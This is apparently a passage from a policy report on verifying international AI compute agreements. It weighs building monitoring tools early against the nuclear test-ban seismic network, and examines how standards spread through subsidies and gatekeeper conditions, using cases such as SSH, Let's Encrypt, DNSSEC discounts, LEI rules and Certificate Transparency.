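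The organisers had probably started before the breach became public, since a week is very little time to gather so many signatures at rival companies. By a count that thezvi reproduces, the signatories were about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. No government has yet adopted their demand.

Historians remember the crises that led to agreements, so we cannot tell from these examples how often an alarm leads to nothing. Demand for AI verification may never come, or may come for something the early builders did not expect. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism thezvi reprints, doubts that security measures and oversight would do any good once AI systems start improving themselves in earnest.

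An advocate of building early can accept most of this, because demand only has to be likely enough to justify the cost. There is also some evidence that governments that want to act but lack a suitable tool will use one they already have. In the summer of 2026, Nolan recounts, the US government used export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company suspended the models entirely for several weeks. Congress had not designed export controls for that purpose.

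### A working tool makes agreement more likely

Scher and Thiergart argue that effective verification "could be a catalyst for international agreements", as it has been before. They cite a single historical study for this and do not develop the argument.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop advancing their AI, though each could secretly restart. In the model, monitoring deters a restart only if the other country has time to respond. The agreement can last while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains by cooperating.

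The time to respond shrinks even if both sides comply, because both keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's worked example, computing power doubles every six months and the weaker country starts six months behind. That country would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, and deterring it would then take more monitoring. Cooperation remains possible until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the first day.

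On these numbers, research that halved the cost of monitoring would add about 13 months, a large gain but still far short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan, which Gan uses as a test case. The payoffs are assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts. In the same model, a race between the two countries is also an equilibrium whatever monitoring costs, so cheap monitoring makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee that the countries will choose it.

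Gan's monitoring cost also leaves out what may be the main reason states refuse inspection. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whose work Gan discusses, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country's secrets to its rival. Making a sensor less revealing might reduce that risk, but making it cheaper doesn't. Research on confidential checks therefore fits the term "catalyst" better than research that only lowers the price.

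### Being unready has a price already

Baker and colleagues argue that the lack of verification already causes losses. More than a dozen countries face US restrictions on buying top AI chips, which stop harmless uses along with military ones. If the United States could check how buyers used the chips, it might be able to replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules, and American firms could sell more.

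By comparison, some of the hardware looks cheap. Ansari describes a design that would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about half a per cent of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. But this estimate covers only chip area, and the design has no working prototype. Ansari also describes a design in which a separate secure processor checks everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, but found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

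A monitoring system can be badly designed, leak secrets or give a government powers that it should not have. A research budget does not include these risks, but they probably matter more than the money. How much weight to give them depends partly on how earlier attempts went, and the most instructive one began in 1976.

### Twenty years of preparing for a nuclear test ban

In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first fully contained underground nuclear test. Its Atomic Energy Commission announced that no seismic station more than 400 kilometres away had detected the explosion. After scientists protested, the commission revised the distance to 3,700 kilometres (Console, 2025, *The GSE Story*). Console belonged to the expert group that later designed the test ban's monitoring system.

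When experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958, the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of events that the network could not identify as either earthquakes or explosions. The Soviet side expected about 20 such events a year and the American side about 100. Nobody built the network, so the two sides had no shared data to settle the disagreement. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

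Experts kept meeting occasionally, but after a meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that one-off meetings would not produce results and that the work needed a permanent group with a political mandate. On July 22, 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its job was to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links between them, and the centres that would process their data, even though there was no treaty for the network to serve.

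By 1984 the group had experts from 30 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, with China as an observer. Its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984) describes a network of more than 50 stations. Each would routinely send short measurements of every signal it detected and supply full recordings on request. The group used weather services' existing telecommunications system to carry the measurements. Two trial exchanges showed that the system could carry them, although the group had no significant experience of transmissions from Africa, South America or Antarctica. The experts admitted that they could not accurately judge the network's abilities without a full trial.

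The group ran three trials. The first, in 1984, mainly exchanged short measurements. The second, in 1991, added full recordings, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area analysed them. By August of that year the group had met for 32 formal sessions, according to its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). For the third trial, the group replaced these centres with a single one in Arlington, Virginia, which ran from January 1995 to February 2000.

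The third trial handled about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. In *Monitoring a CTBT*, Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, attributes this to careful planning and several small tests beforehand. The trial was voluntary and had no penalties, but he reports that recruiting countries was still harder and took much longer than expected, and that new participants often joined only with another country's money or technical help.

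Diplomats finished the treaty in 1996. That September, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) recorded that 60 countries had taken part in the third trial. Of the seismic stations in the draft treaty, 32 of the 50 primary ones and 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones were already sending data. The trial centre passed its software to a permanent centre in Vienna in stages until early 2002, and many of the group's members kept working on the system there.

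The treaty is still not in force. It has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, but it takes effect only when all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it, and some of them, including the United States and China, have not. The monitoring system is running anyway, under a preparatory commission that the signatories set up in November 1996. It has 337 stations, more than 90 per cent of which are operational, according to the Japan Geoscience Union. Scientists also use the data to study earthquakes, volcanoes and tsunamis.

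States can thus build, pay for and use a monitoring system that no treaty in force requires. They can't use all of it, because on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect. But a state that tests a bomb today has to expect the network to detect the test.

The case gives much less support to the idea that monitoring leads to agreement. Monitoring has improved for thirty years, and the remaining states still have not ratified. It probably did not bring about the negotiations either, since they began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and more than 17 years after the experts started work. The experts' work probably did save time once governments wanted a treaty, because the negotiators had a tested design to start from and nearly two-thirds of the primary stations were running before anyone signed.

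AI chips are harder to monitor than nuclear tests in at least two ways. A seismic station can detect an explosion from another continent, while a device that checks a training run has to sit in a rival's data centre, close to valuable secrets. The group also had two decades to improve one basic idea, because the physics of seismic waves did not change between 1976 and 1996, whereas people designing monitors for AI chips can't count on the technology staying the same for that long.

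### What can go wrong with building early

Designers who have no users yet have to guess what users will need. The seismic experts expected the treaty to keep most or all of the 90 auxiliary stations in their third trial, but only 38 of them were on its final list. The trial had too many stations in North America, Europe and Australia because those were the ones available. The mistake did little harm, since the extra stations had given the data centre a realistic amount of work and could go back to ordinary seismology, but a wrong guess in a chip's design remains until the chip is replaced.

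Similar guesses already appear in AI monitoring. Ansari reports that software that tries to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, or published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. A regulator would need both results before accusing anyone, and a designer working with a regulator would have to produce them. This is a good reason to run pilot programmes with companies and government institutes, and to hire testers to attack the software, as Baker and colleagues recommend.

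Thresholds go out of date even faster than designs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that the computing power behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are far from the frontier. It also misses more and more of the models it was meant to cover, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this amount falls to a third each year, so a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. A builder can avoid much of this trouble by making a tool that records the amount of computing and leaving the threshold to a rule that officials can change.

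Without a treaty to define what a monitoring system is for, a government may use its records for surveillance that the designers would have opposed. Monitoring is also likely to expand to smaller sites, because developers can split a training run among them, as explained earlier. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that people could pool gaming computers for the same purpose. If they could, monitoring would reach into private homes.

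Baker and colleagues propose to reduce this danger by limiting verification to very large amounts of computing, analysing the data without exposing it, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These are sensible limits, but a later government could drop the ones that exist only as rules. Building the chip without a remote shut-off is therefore a stronger protection than promising not to use one.

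Whoever builds first may also end up controlling the standard, since an early tracker sets the record format. In Katz and Shapiro's model, described earlier, the firms with the largest networks tend to oppose compatibility with rivals. Belfield expects early institutions to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. That pressure could equally entrench a poor standard, or one that suits a single chipmaker.

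One way round this problem is to have a public body do the building. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a dedicated programme in a US national laboratory to develop ways to verify treaties on powerful AI, perhaps together with a similar British effort. This would keep the work out of a chipmaker's hands, but China is unlikely to trust a design from an American weapons laboratory more than one from NVIDIA. The seismic group had less trouble with trust because Soviet experts joined the American ones within about a year, before the group published its first design in 1978. Open designs that anyone can inspect would also help, and Ansari notes that some already exist for security processors.

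### A procedure for deciding

None of these objections applies equally to every part of a tool, so it makes sense to decide part by part.

**A planner should compare lead time with warning time.** Lead time runs from the start of work to a working tool. Warning time runs from when a government decides it wants the tool to when it needs the tool in use. The work can wait if the lead time is shorter. Otherwise, the government would have to manage without the tool for the difference between the two. Nobody knows the warning time for AI, so a planner should try several. The test ban negotiators took between two and three years, while a serious incident might leave a few months.

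Building a tool early is like buying an option, which pays off only if demand arrives. Its value is the chance that demand arrives while the design is still useful, times the chance that the tool then works, times the losses from the delay it avoids. The planner compares this value with the cost of the work plus the expected harm from misuse.

**Steps that are easy to undo can start first.** A government can easily abandon a prototype, a record format or a team of inspectors, but it can't easily take back a shut-off switch in a million chips or a trade secret that an inspector has seen. The easily undone steps are worth starting even with modest odds of success. The others should wait until they have a real user and have been tested by people trying to defeat them. Waiting can also be irreversible, because every chip that leaves the factory without a record adds to a fast-growing untracked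 stock. Recording serial numbers at the point of sale is therefore worth doing early, even if the records turn out to be permanent. Belfield's plan for a chip agreement follows roughly this order, starting with unique IDs and a registry, then adding audits, and then security features on the chip.

The numbers in this example are invented. A government is considering a monitoring device that it could add to existing AI servers. Design and testing would take 24 months and cost $60 million. Manufacturing and installation would take another 12 months and cost $600 million. The government expects 12 months' warning before it needs the device, so if it waits for that warning to start work, the device will be 24 months late. It estimates that each month of delay would cost $100 million, or $2.4 billion in total.

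Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that demand comes after the design is finished but before it is obsolete, and a 50 per cent chance that the device then works. Designing it now costs $60 million and saves an expected $240 million (0.2 × 0.5 × $2.4 billion). The design would be worth paying for as long as the chance of demand was above 5 per cent.

Manufacturing the devices now, by contrast, would cost more than it is expected to save. With a finished design and 12 months' warning, the government can manufacture and install them in time, so making them earlier gains nothing. With only three months' warning, the devices would be nine months late, at a cost of $900 million. Avoiding that delay is worth an expected $90 million, far less than the $600 million cost of making and installing the devices now, even allowing for the chance that the government would have to spend that money later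 anyway. Installed devices could also be abused. A 5 per cent chance of abuse that does $2 billion of harm would add $100 million to the expected cost of installing early, but almost nothing to the cost of a prototype in a laboratory.

The government should therefore pay for the design and the tests, but not yet for manufacturing. This depends heavily on whether the design will still work with later chips. If chips change so quickly that the device has only a 10 per cent chance of working when demand comes, the expected saving falls to $48 million, less than the $60 million the design costs. The government would then do better to spend the money on the parts that outlast a generation of chips, such as record formats, trained inspectors and rules about who may see the data.

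## Paying for adoption or making it useful to the adopter

Even a well-tested tool will go unused if adopting it leaves each adopter worse off. An outsider can change that in four ways: pay whoever adopts, build shared tools that make adoption cheaper for everyone, bundle the standard with something adopters already want, or start inside one organisation that benefits even if no one else adopts. Which of these works depends on why potential adopters are holding back.

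Paying adopters fits a coordination problem best, because the payments can stop once adoption passes the tipping point.

Shared tools suit firms that would gain from a standard but find it too expensive or difficult to adopt. Suppose adoption would cost each of 100 firms 30. Paying each of them 15 costs 1,500. A free program that saves each firm 15 in staff time changes their decisions just as much, and might cost 500 to write. It also saves later adopters money, though somebody has to maintain it.

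Bundling a standard with something useful can get firms to adopt it even if they gain nothing from the standard itself. For example, a cloud firm might install NVIDIA's free fleet tool to spot overheating chips. But the firm may then maintain only the part it wanted.

Starting inside one organisation makes sense when the problem is coordination and that organisation holds a large part of the network. If the tipping point is 30 per cent of machines and one company runs 35 per cent, its management can pass it with one decision. But if the benefits go to outsiders, no organisation has a reason to start.

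### SSH, which companies adopted for themselves

Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to remote computers and run commands. It replaced older programs that exposed passwords to eavesdroppers. Ozment and Schechter summarise a 2003 study by Nicholas Rosasco and David Larochelle, who concluded that network effects did little to hold SSH back. A company's staff mostly log in to the company's own servers, so a company that switched got nearly the full benefit at once, whatever other companies did. The new command worked much like the old ones, so switching took little effort, and administrators could require it.

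SSH also avoided the problem of turning away non-adopters. The program records which servers have proved their identity and requires proof from them on later connections. The first connection is still exposed, but administrators could tell staff through other channels that a server had switched to SSH. This explanation is convincing, but it includes no adoption figures.

The same approach failed with IPsec, a standard for encrypting any internet traffic. Organisations adopted it for private networks that connect their staff to a company server. Ozment and Schechter found that this did nothing to spread IPsec elsewhere, because one company's private network is useless to anyone outside it.

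A company that owns its data centres could adopt attestation as companies adopted SSH. It could require its machines to prove to one another what software they are running before they share model weights. Chip tracking is more like IPsec, because an operator usually knows where its own chips are, and a customs officer can't use the operator's private inventory until the operator files it.

### Web encryption

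HTTPS encrypts web traffic and stops outsiders from reading or altering a page on its way to the reader. A site that uses it needs a certificate, in which a trusted organisation vouches that an encryption key belongs to that site. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter reported fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million domain names under .com alone.

Visa and Mastercard had already made HTTPS compulsory for online merchants. Merchants and banks complied, but few others adopted it. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and a sports club that took no card payments had little reason to buy one. Browsers kept connecting without encryption by default, because refusing unencrypted sites would have cut users off from most of the web.

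Certificates took work as well as money. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, Aertsen (2016) lists requesting and installing a certificate, repeating this every year or two, and dealing with the outage if somebody forgets. Most small sites run on hosting companies' servers, so a host with 100,000 customers would have had to do this work 100,000 times. It might also have preferred to sell HTTPS as an extra with its more profitable packages.

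Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a non-profit, opened to the public in November 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the web server can request and renew them automatically. In its first year, at least 2 per cent of the world's registered domains used it in a given month. Aertsen attributes 68 per cent of the growth to hosting companies. Three companies, which obtained certificates in bulk for their customers' sites, accounted for 47 per cent.

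A few decisions by large hosts brought in many small sites whose owners would probably never have acted. Aertsen thought the automation might prove pivotal, because other certificate authorities could copy it even if their business models ruled out free certificates.

Browser makers also pressed websites to encrypt. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. According to Mozilla's data from its Firefox browser, roughly 40 per cent of the pages people loaded were encrypted when Let's Encrypt opened, and roughly 80 per cent were by early 2020. The starting figure was already high because Google, Facebook and a few other giants had switched, and people spend much of their time on those sites, so it can't be compared with the count of certificates in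 2006.

The timing only partly separates the causes. Let's Encrypt's first year came before Chrome's first warnings, so the warnings cannot have caused that year's growth, except where site owners anticipated them. From 2017 onwards, both the free certificates and the warnings encouraged sites to encrypt. Search engines had also begun to favour encrypted sites, and some web features worked only on them, which is a form of bundling. No comparable group of sites got the certificates without the warnings, so nobody can say how much of the later rise each one caused.

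The order probably mattered, though, because before Let's Encrypt, the owner of a small site could have removed a warning only by buying a certificate and renewing it by hand. Afterwards, the owner's host could often obtain and renew one for free.

### American health records

The United States spent far more to get hospitals and doctors to replace paper records with electronic ones. The HITECH Act of 2009 funded a $27 billion programme of payments to those that switched, according to the American Hospital Association (2017).

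Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues tested whether the payments worked by comparing 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for them with 851 that were not, Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* reports. The law excluded rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals, the American Hospital Association (2016) explains. In the eligible group, the share with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 afterwards. In the excluded group, it rose by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 afterwards, Healthcare Dive reports.

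Adoption therefore sped up by 11 points a year where money was available and by 3.2 points where it was not. According to AJMC, the researchers credit the Act with the difference of just under 8 points a year.

This assumes that adoption would have sped up equally in both groups without the payments. Psychiatric hospitals differ a lot from surgical ones, and the eligible hospitals were already adopting faster before the payments began, so some of the 8 points may reflect an existing trend. The estimate could also be too low, because excluded hospitals could buy software that vendors had improved for eligible hospitals, and this may have helped them adopt. The effect is large enough that neither problem is likely to eliminate it.

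The records worked less well for exchanging data. Eligible hospitals shared information electronically more often than excluded ones, according to the American Hospital Association. But in 2017, after the spending, Adler-Milstein and colleagues wrote that "real challenges remain, particularly in the domains of interoperability and usability" (interoperability is the ability of different systems to exchange and use data).

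One likely reason is that a hospital gets much of the value of electronic records from using them internally, as companies did with SSH. When a patient moves, the benefit of a readable file goes to the next hospital, which may be a competitor. Paying hospitals to install and use a system does little to encourage sharing unless the payment depends on successful exchange of records.

The National Academy of Medicine's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* reports that the researchers thought the Act could be a model for spreading other valuable technologies. The Act is a better model for technologies that are useful to a single buyer than for those whose value depends on exchange between users. Adler-Milstein told Medical Xpress (2017) that the programme might not yet feel like money well spent, but would in a decade, as the systems improved.

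### Discounts for signed domain names

DNSSEC, which Ozment and Schechter hoped would help other standards spread, is a security extension to the internet's address directory. The company that manages a domain name signs its directory entries, and internet providers check the signatures before they send a customer to the address. Signatures are useless if nobody checks them, and checking achieves little if few names are signed.

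SIDN, the registry that runs the Dutch .nl domain, first tried publicity. It then offered registrars, the companies that sell domain names and often manage them, €0.20 a year for each name signed with DNSSEC, according to *DNSSEC for .nl* (Henneke, 2019). That was only 5 or 6 per cent of the basic price of a name. SIDN forecast that the number of signed names would reach about 940,000, but it reached 1.5 million over roughly the same period. By December 2014, more than 36 per cent of .nl names were signed, the Internet Society (2014) reported.

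The Swedish registry had offered DNSSEC signing to every owner of a .se name since 2007, but few took it up. The number of signed names rose from 4,299 in early 2011 to 171,650 at the end of that year, after the registry ran a December campaign with its registrars (Goldstein Report's *Number Of DNSSEC Signed .SE Domains Soars*). By 2014 the registry was also paying a bonus for DNSSEC, according to .SE's *How do we do it?* (2014).

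*DNSSEC Operational Practices* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that the discounts worked, through a comparison of large and small operators in July 2017.

| Domain | Discount | Signed names | Signed by large operators | Signed by small operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **.nl** | Yes | 52% | 63% | 9% |
| **.se** | Yes | 51% | 63% | 5% |
| **.com** | No | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
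| **.net** | No | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| **.org** | No | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

*The last two columns give the share of each group's own names that carried signatures.*

At €0.20 a name, a Dutch registrar with 400,000 signed names would receive €80,000 a year, while one with 100 would receive €20. Size alone cannot explain why the large Dutch and Swedish operators signed so much more, because large operators under .com signed no more often than small ones.

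Henneke mentions other things that helped, including technical support, information in Dutch, new software and a government list under which public bodies had to adopt DNSSEC or explain why not. The small Dutch operators had access to much of this and had almost no money at stake. Their 9 per cent is therefore a rough guide to what the Netherlands might have achieved without the discount, although small firms may also have had less time to spare.

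The Nordic countries show the same divide. In 2018, van Rijswijk-Deij put the signed share at 58 per cent in Norway, which had also offered discounts, and 54 per cent in Sweden, but 3 per cent or less in Iceland, Denmark and Finland.

Signing did not quickly lead to checking in the Netherlands. Henneke reports that telecoms companies were too big to care about SIDN's incentives and feared support calls from customers who ran into errors. Two major providers were watching each other. Then one of them, KPN, turned on checking for its broadband and mobile customers, who made up 30 to 40 per cent of Dutch internet users. That brought the share of Dutch users covered by checking to 50 per cent, behind Germany at 55 and Switzerland at 62, according to SIDN's *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers*.

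Norway did better. Its registry, Norid, reports that 54 per cent of domain names were signed within months of the launch in 2014, that this motivated internet providers to start checking signatures, and that checking reached 75 per cent. But Norid had funded both discounts for registrars and a day's training for providers in checking signatures.

APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of use worldwide involved checking DNSSEC signatures in 2025, while only 7 per cent of domain names had working signatures. This gap suggests that checking depends more on a few large providers than on the number of signed names. An agency that paid cloud firms to enrol their chips could likewise end up with a full registry that no customs office consults. It would do better to recruit a large customs office at the same time.

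Domain names can also get signed without discounts. Under .com, which offered none, signed names rose from 1.5 million at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023, though that was only about 4 per cent of the total (CircleID, 2023). APNIC proposes following Let's Encrypt's example by automating the awkward step of getting a domain's new key to the registry. Several national registries, including the Swiss, Czech and Swedish ones, already do this, but the operator of .com needs approval from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system.

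### How subsidies go wrong

In Norway, DNSSEC adoption outlasted the payments that encouraged it. Norid offered its discount for two years and added a last bonus in December 2017, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*. The share of signed domains was still above half in August 2022. Signing largely runs by itself once a registrar has set it up, so stopping would also take work. A tracking scheme that needs staff to answer questions every month would be more likely to lose members when the payments ended.

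Adopters may also do only the work they are paid for. Operators with a large presence in the Netherlands and Sweden managed more than a third of the signed names under .com, .net and .org, probably because they used one set-up for all their customers. For about half of those names, they had done most of the work but left out the link to the parent directory that lets anyone check the signature, so the signing added no security. Van Rijswijk-Deij suggests that the operators did not bother to finish because no discount applied to names under .com, .net and .org.

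Box-ticking is harder to spot because the official count is still high. Under security guidance, operators should replace their signing keys regularly, but neither discount required them to. Large Dutch operators kept to the recommended schedule for only 8 per cent of their signed names, against 39 per cent for small operators. In Sweden the figures were 6 and 43 per cent. Most of the names that were not on schedule had the same key throughout the study, which lasted more than a year.

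Small operators, who had little to gain from the discount, also missed the schedule more often than not, so money explains only part of the neglect. Replacing keys is difficult, and a mistake can make a site unreachable. Large and small operators differed much less on key length, which they had to choose only once. An auditor looking for box-ticking should therefore measure something the scheme does not reward, preferably one that takes repeated effort.

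A payer can also change what it rewards. SIDN's later programme, the Registrar Scorecard, distinguishes between correctly and incorrectly signed names, which the first one did not, according to SIDN Labs' *XXL detection of DNSSEC validation errors*. (Henneke's account differs, since it includes a deduction for errors in the original offer.)

The American programme tried to pay for "meaningful use" of health records as well as for buying a system. In the first 18 months, 52 per cent of eligible hospitals attested to meaningful use, and another 24 per cent qualified by adopting, implementing or upgrading a system, according to *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs* (2013). Small hospitals were less likely to qualify than large ones, much as small Dutch operators gained little from a payment per name. A flat payment per enrolled chip would likewise favour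 the largest cloud firms, which can spread the fixed cost over the most chips.

Subsidies also go to parties that would have adopted anyway. A payer can estimate how many by following a similar group that gets no subsidy, as Adler-Milstein and colleagues did. They credited the Act with 8 of the 14.2 percentage points that eligible hospitals gained each year, which implies that more than two-fifths of the adoption would have happened without it.

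That makes each additional adopter much more expensive than the average payment suggests. According to Health Data Management, acute-care hospitals received $21 billion in incentives, or about $5 million for each of the 4,268 eligible hospitals in the study. Eight percentage points a year from 2011 to 2015 adds up to 40 per cent of those hospitals, or about 1,700, so the incentives cost about $12 million per additional adopter. This figure is rough because the payments rewarded use as well as adoption, and some of the 1,700 would presumably have adopted a few years later.

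The Dutch discount wasted little money at first, when hardly anyone signed without being paid. But a yearly payment becomes more wasteful as adoption becomes established. At €0.20 each, the 3.2 million names signed as of 2019 would cost €640,000 a year, and if Dutch registrars are like Norwegian ones, most would keep those names signed without the discount. SIDN's *Annual Report 2025* puts the signed share at more than 60 per cent and describes further progress as slow.

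The same money may achieve more on a new standard. In 2025 SIDN began paying for the adoption of security.txt, a small file that tells researchers where to report a website's flaws, and the share of Dutch sites with a valid one rose from 2.8 to 12.9 per cent within a year. SIDN plans to evaluate all its incentives, and could test whether the old discount still has an effect by ending it for a random tenth of registrars and seeing whether they stop signing.

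## Making adoption a condition of market access

A gatekeeper controls access to something that firms want and makes adoption a condition of entry. Unlike discounts and bonuses, this doesn't need a budget. A medical journal can refuse to publish a study, a browser can block a website, and a regulator's computer system can reject a trade report.

### How a gatekeeper's condition works

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that adopting costs a firm 30. A law requires every firm to adopt and sets a fine of 200, but inspectors catch only one offender in twenty. A firm that ignores the law can expect to lose 10, so it saves 20 by not adopting. At that rate, the fine would have to exceed 600 for adopting to be cheaper. Now suppose a gatekeeper controls sales worth 100 to the firm and turns away anyone who has not adopted. Not adopting then costs the firm 100 for certain.

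Any firm that wants to enter the market must show the record and is automatically refused without it, so no inspector has to find the offenders. This condition can break both of the deadlocks described earlier because a firm that stays out loses access whatever the others do. A firm that was waiting for others no longer has to guess what they will do. In the chip-tracking example, a free-rider was 10 better off outside once everyone else had joined, so it would join if staying out meant losing access worth more than 10. The first firm to join gains almost nothing from an empty registry, so access would have to be worth about 30 to that firm.

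| | What a non-adopter faces | Who has to notice | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General mandate** | A fine, if caught | Inspectors | Too many offenders for the inspectors |
| **Partial mandate** | A fine, if it is one of the parties covered | Inspectors, with fewer firms to watch | The other firms gain too little to follow |
| **Shift of liability** | The bill for harm that adoption would have prevented | The victim, who has to prove the case | Harm without a victim who can sue |
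| **Gatekeeper's condition** | Refusal at the point of entry | Nobody, since the applicant must show the record | Another way in |

Shifting liability works best when a victim can prove who caused the harm. A bank whose data leaked from a rented machine could recover its loss from a cloud firm that had not used attestation, but nobody would bring such a claim over a chip that ended up with a foreign army. A small firm may also take the risk of being sued, since it can go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

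### Medical journals and unregistered trials

A drug company could once run several trials of a drug, publish the favourable ones and leave no public record of the rest. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, people had argued in the medical literature for more than thirty years that every trial should be published and that researchers should be open about how they run trials. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials.

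According to *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, the editors required trials that began recruiting on or after July 1, 2005 to register before enrolling their first patient, and gave older trials until September 13. An entry had to state, among other things, the treatment, the hypothesis, the outcomes to be measured, the number of patients and who was funding the trial. When the editors announced the policy, only ClinicalTrials.gov met their criteria for a register. The US National Library of Medicine had opened it in 2000, and anyone could search it for free.

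ClinicalTrials.gov grew from 13,153 registered trials on May 20, 2005 to 22,714 on October 11, a rise of 73 per cent (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005, *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*). It added about 465 trials a week over that period, compared with an average of fewer than 50 a week in its first five years.

The editors' rule was probably the main cause. Its deadline applied to researchers in both countries, and Japan's new register also peaked around September 2005, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. Much of the peak consisted of late registrations of older trials. In Japan, registrations then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. The American register kept more of its gains. *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011) reports about 330 new trials a week in September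 2010, although by then US law also required many trials to be registered.

### "No LEI, no trade"

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one company or other legal body in financial records. From January 3, 2018, European Union rules required investment firms to include each corporate client's LEI when reporting that client's trades to regulators. Trading venues also had to identify each security's issuer by LEI.

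Regulators enforced this rule, which the trade press called "no LEI, no trade", through the reporting system. According to a briefing note by ICMA, a trade association for the bond market, the system was to reject any report in which the client's LEI was missing or had been issued after the trade, so a client couldn't trade first and get an LEI later. Investment firms that couldn't file a valid report had to turn the client away, so regulators never had to contact clients directly.

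Two weeks before the start, ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, announced six months of relief because some investment firms would not get codes from all their clients in time. A firm could serve a client without a code if it first collected the documents needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. It then had to apply immediately and report the trade once the code arrived, as AIMA's *ESMA statement on client LEIs* (2017) explains. Even this small concession required the FCA, the British regulator, to change a validation rule in its reporting system.

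The relief was well designed, because a client still had to do something before it could trade, while the investment firm took over most of the paperwork. The relief also had an end date and a narrow scope. McCann FitzGerald's *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed* notes that other EU laws requiring the code, such as the one on reporting derivatives, stayed in force.

But the episode also exposed a weakness of gates. A regulator that enforces one while many customers have yet to comply damages the market it is supposed to protect, and clients who expect it to back down have less reason to hurry. ESMA did not report how many clients lacked codes in its announcement, so the announcement shows how the gate worked but not how much it raised adoption.

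### Browsers and public certificate logs

Browsers trust certificate authorities to vouch for websites. In 2011 one authority wrongly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran. Any authority can vouch for any website, so a single bad one puts every site at risk. Certificate Transparency exposes bad certificates by having authorities submit each new one to public logs that nobody can edit afterwards. Each log returns a signed receipt, which the browser checks for when it opens the site. Google can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

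No browser could demand receipts from every site at once, because most of the web would have stopped working. Google's Chrome browser, which had more than two billion installations, therefore introduced the requirement in stages. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019), in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, describe them:

- From early 2015, Chrome stopped showing a company's legal name beside the web address if its premium "extended validation" certificate lacked receipts.
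- From June 2016, it rejected new certificates from Symantec, an authority that had issued bad ones, unless they were in the logs.
- From late July 2018, it blocked any site whose certificate dated from after April 30, 2018 and lacked receipts, although users could usually click past the warning.

In the week ending February 1, 2018, Chrome could penalise missing receipts on only 15 per cent of encrypted connections, but 63 per cent already had enough receipts. By the beginning of September, the requirement, which Chrome enforced by blocking, covered 43 per cent of connections, and 99.5 per cent of those complied. But among users who had agreed to send reports, the number of websites causing errors rose from 119 in one week of early summer to 9,649 in one week of early September. Most of the researchers worked for Google, so this is largely the company's evaluation of its own requirement,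 though anyone can check the logs.

As with Let's Encrypt, a few large certificate authorities and hosting companies made the change for a great many small sites, so most site owners did not have to do anything. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, 42 per cent of those that complied used certificates from Cloudflare, which logged all of its certificates even though no browser required it to.

### Signing phone calls

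Fraudsters can make a false number appear on the phone of the person they call. To counter this, the American phone industry uses STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards that works much like attestation. The phone company where a call starts signs the caller's number and grades how much it knows about the caller. It gives an A if it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number, a B if it knows only the customer, and a C if it knows neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result to label or block the call.

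The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, first tried a threat, proposing to require signing if the major companies did not start voluntarily by the end of 2019 (FCC 2020). By the time the FCC made signing compulsory in 2020, Congress had passed a law with a deadline of June 30, 2021. Many small companies got one or two more years.
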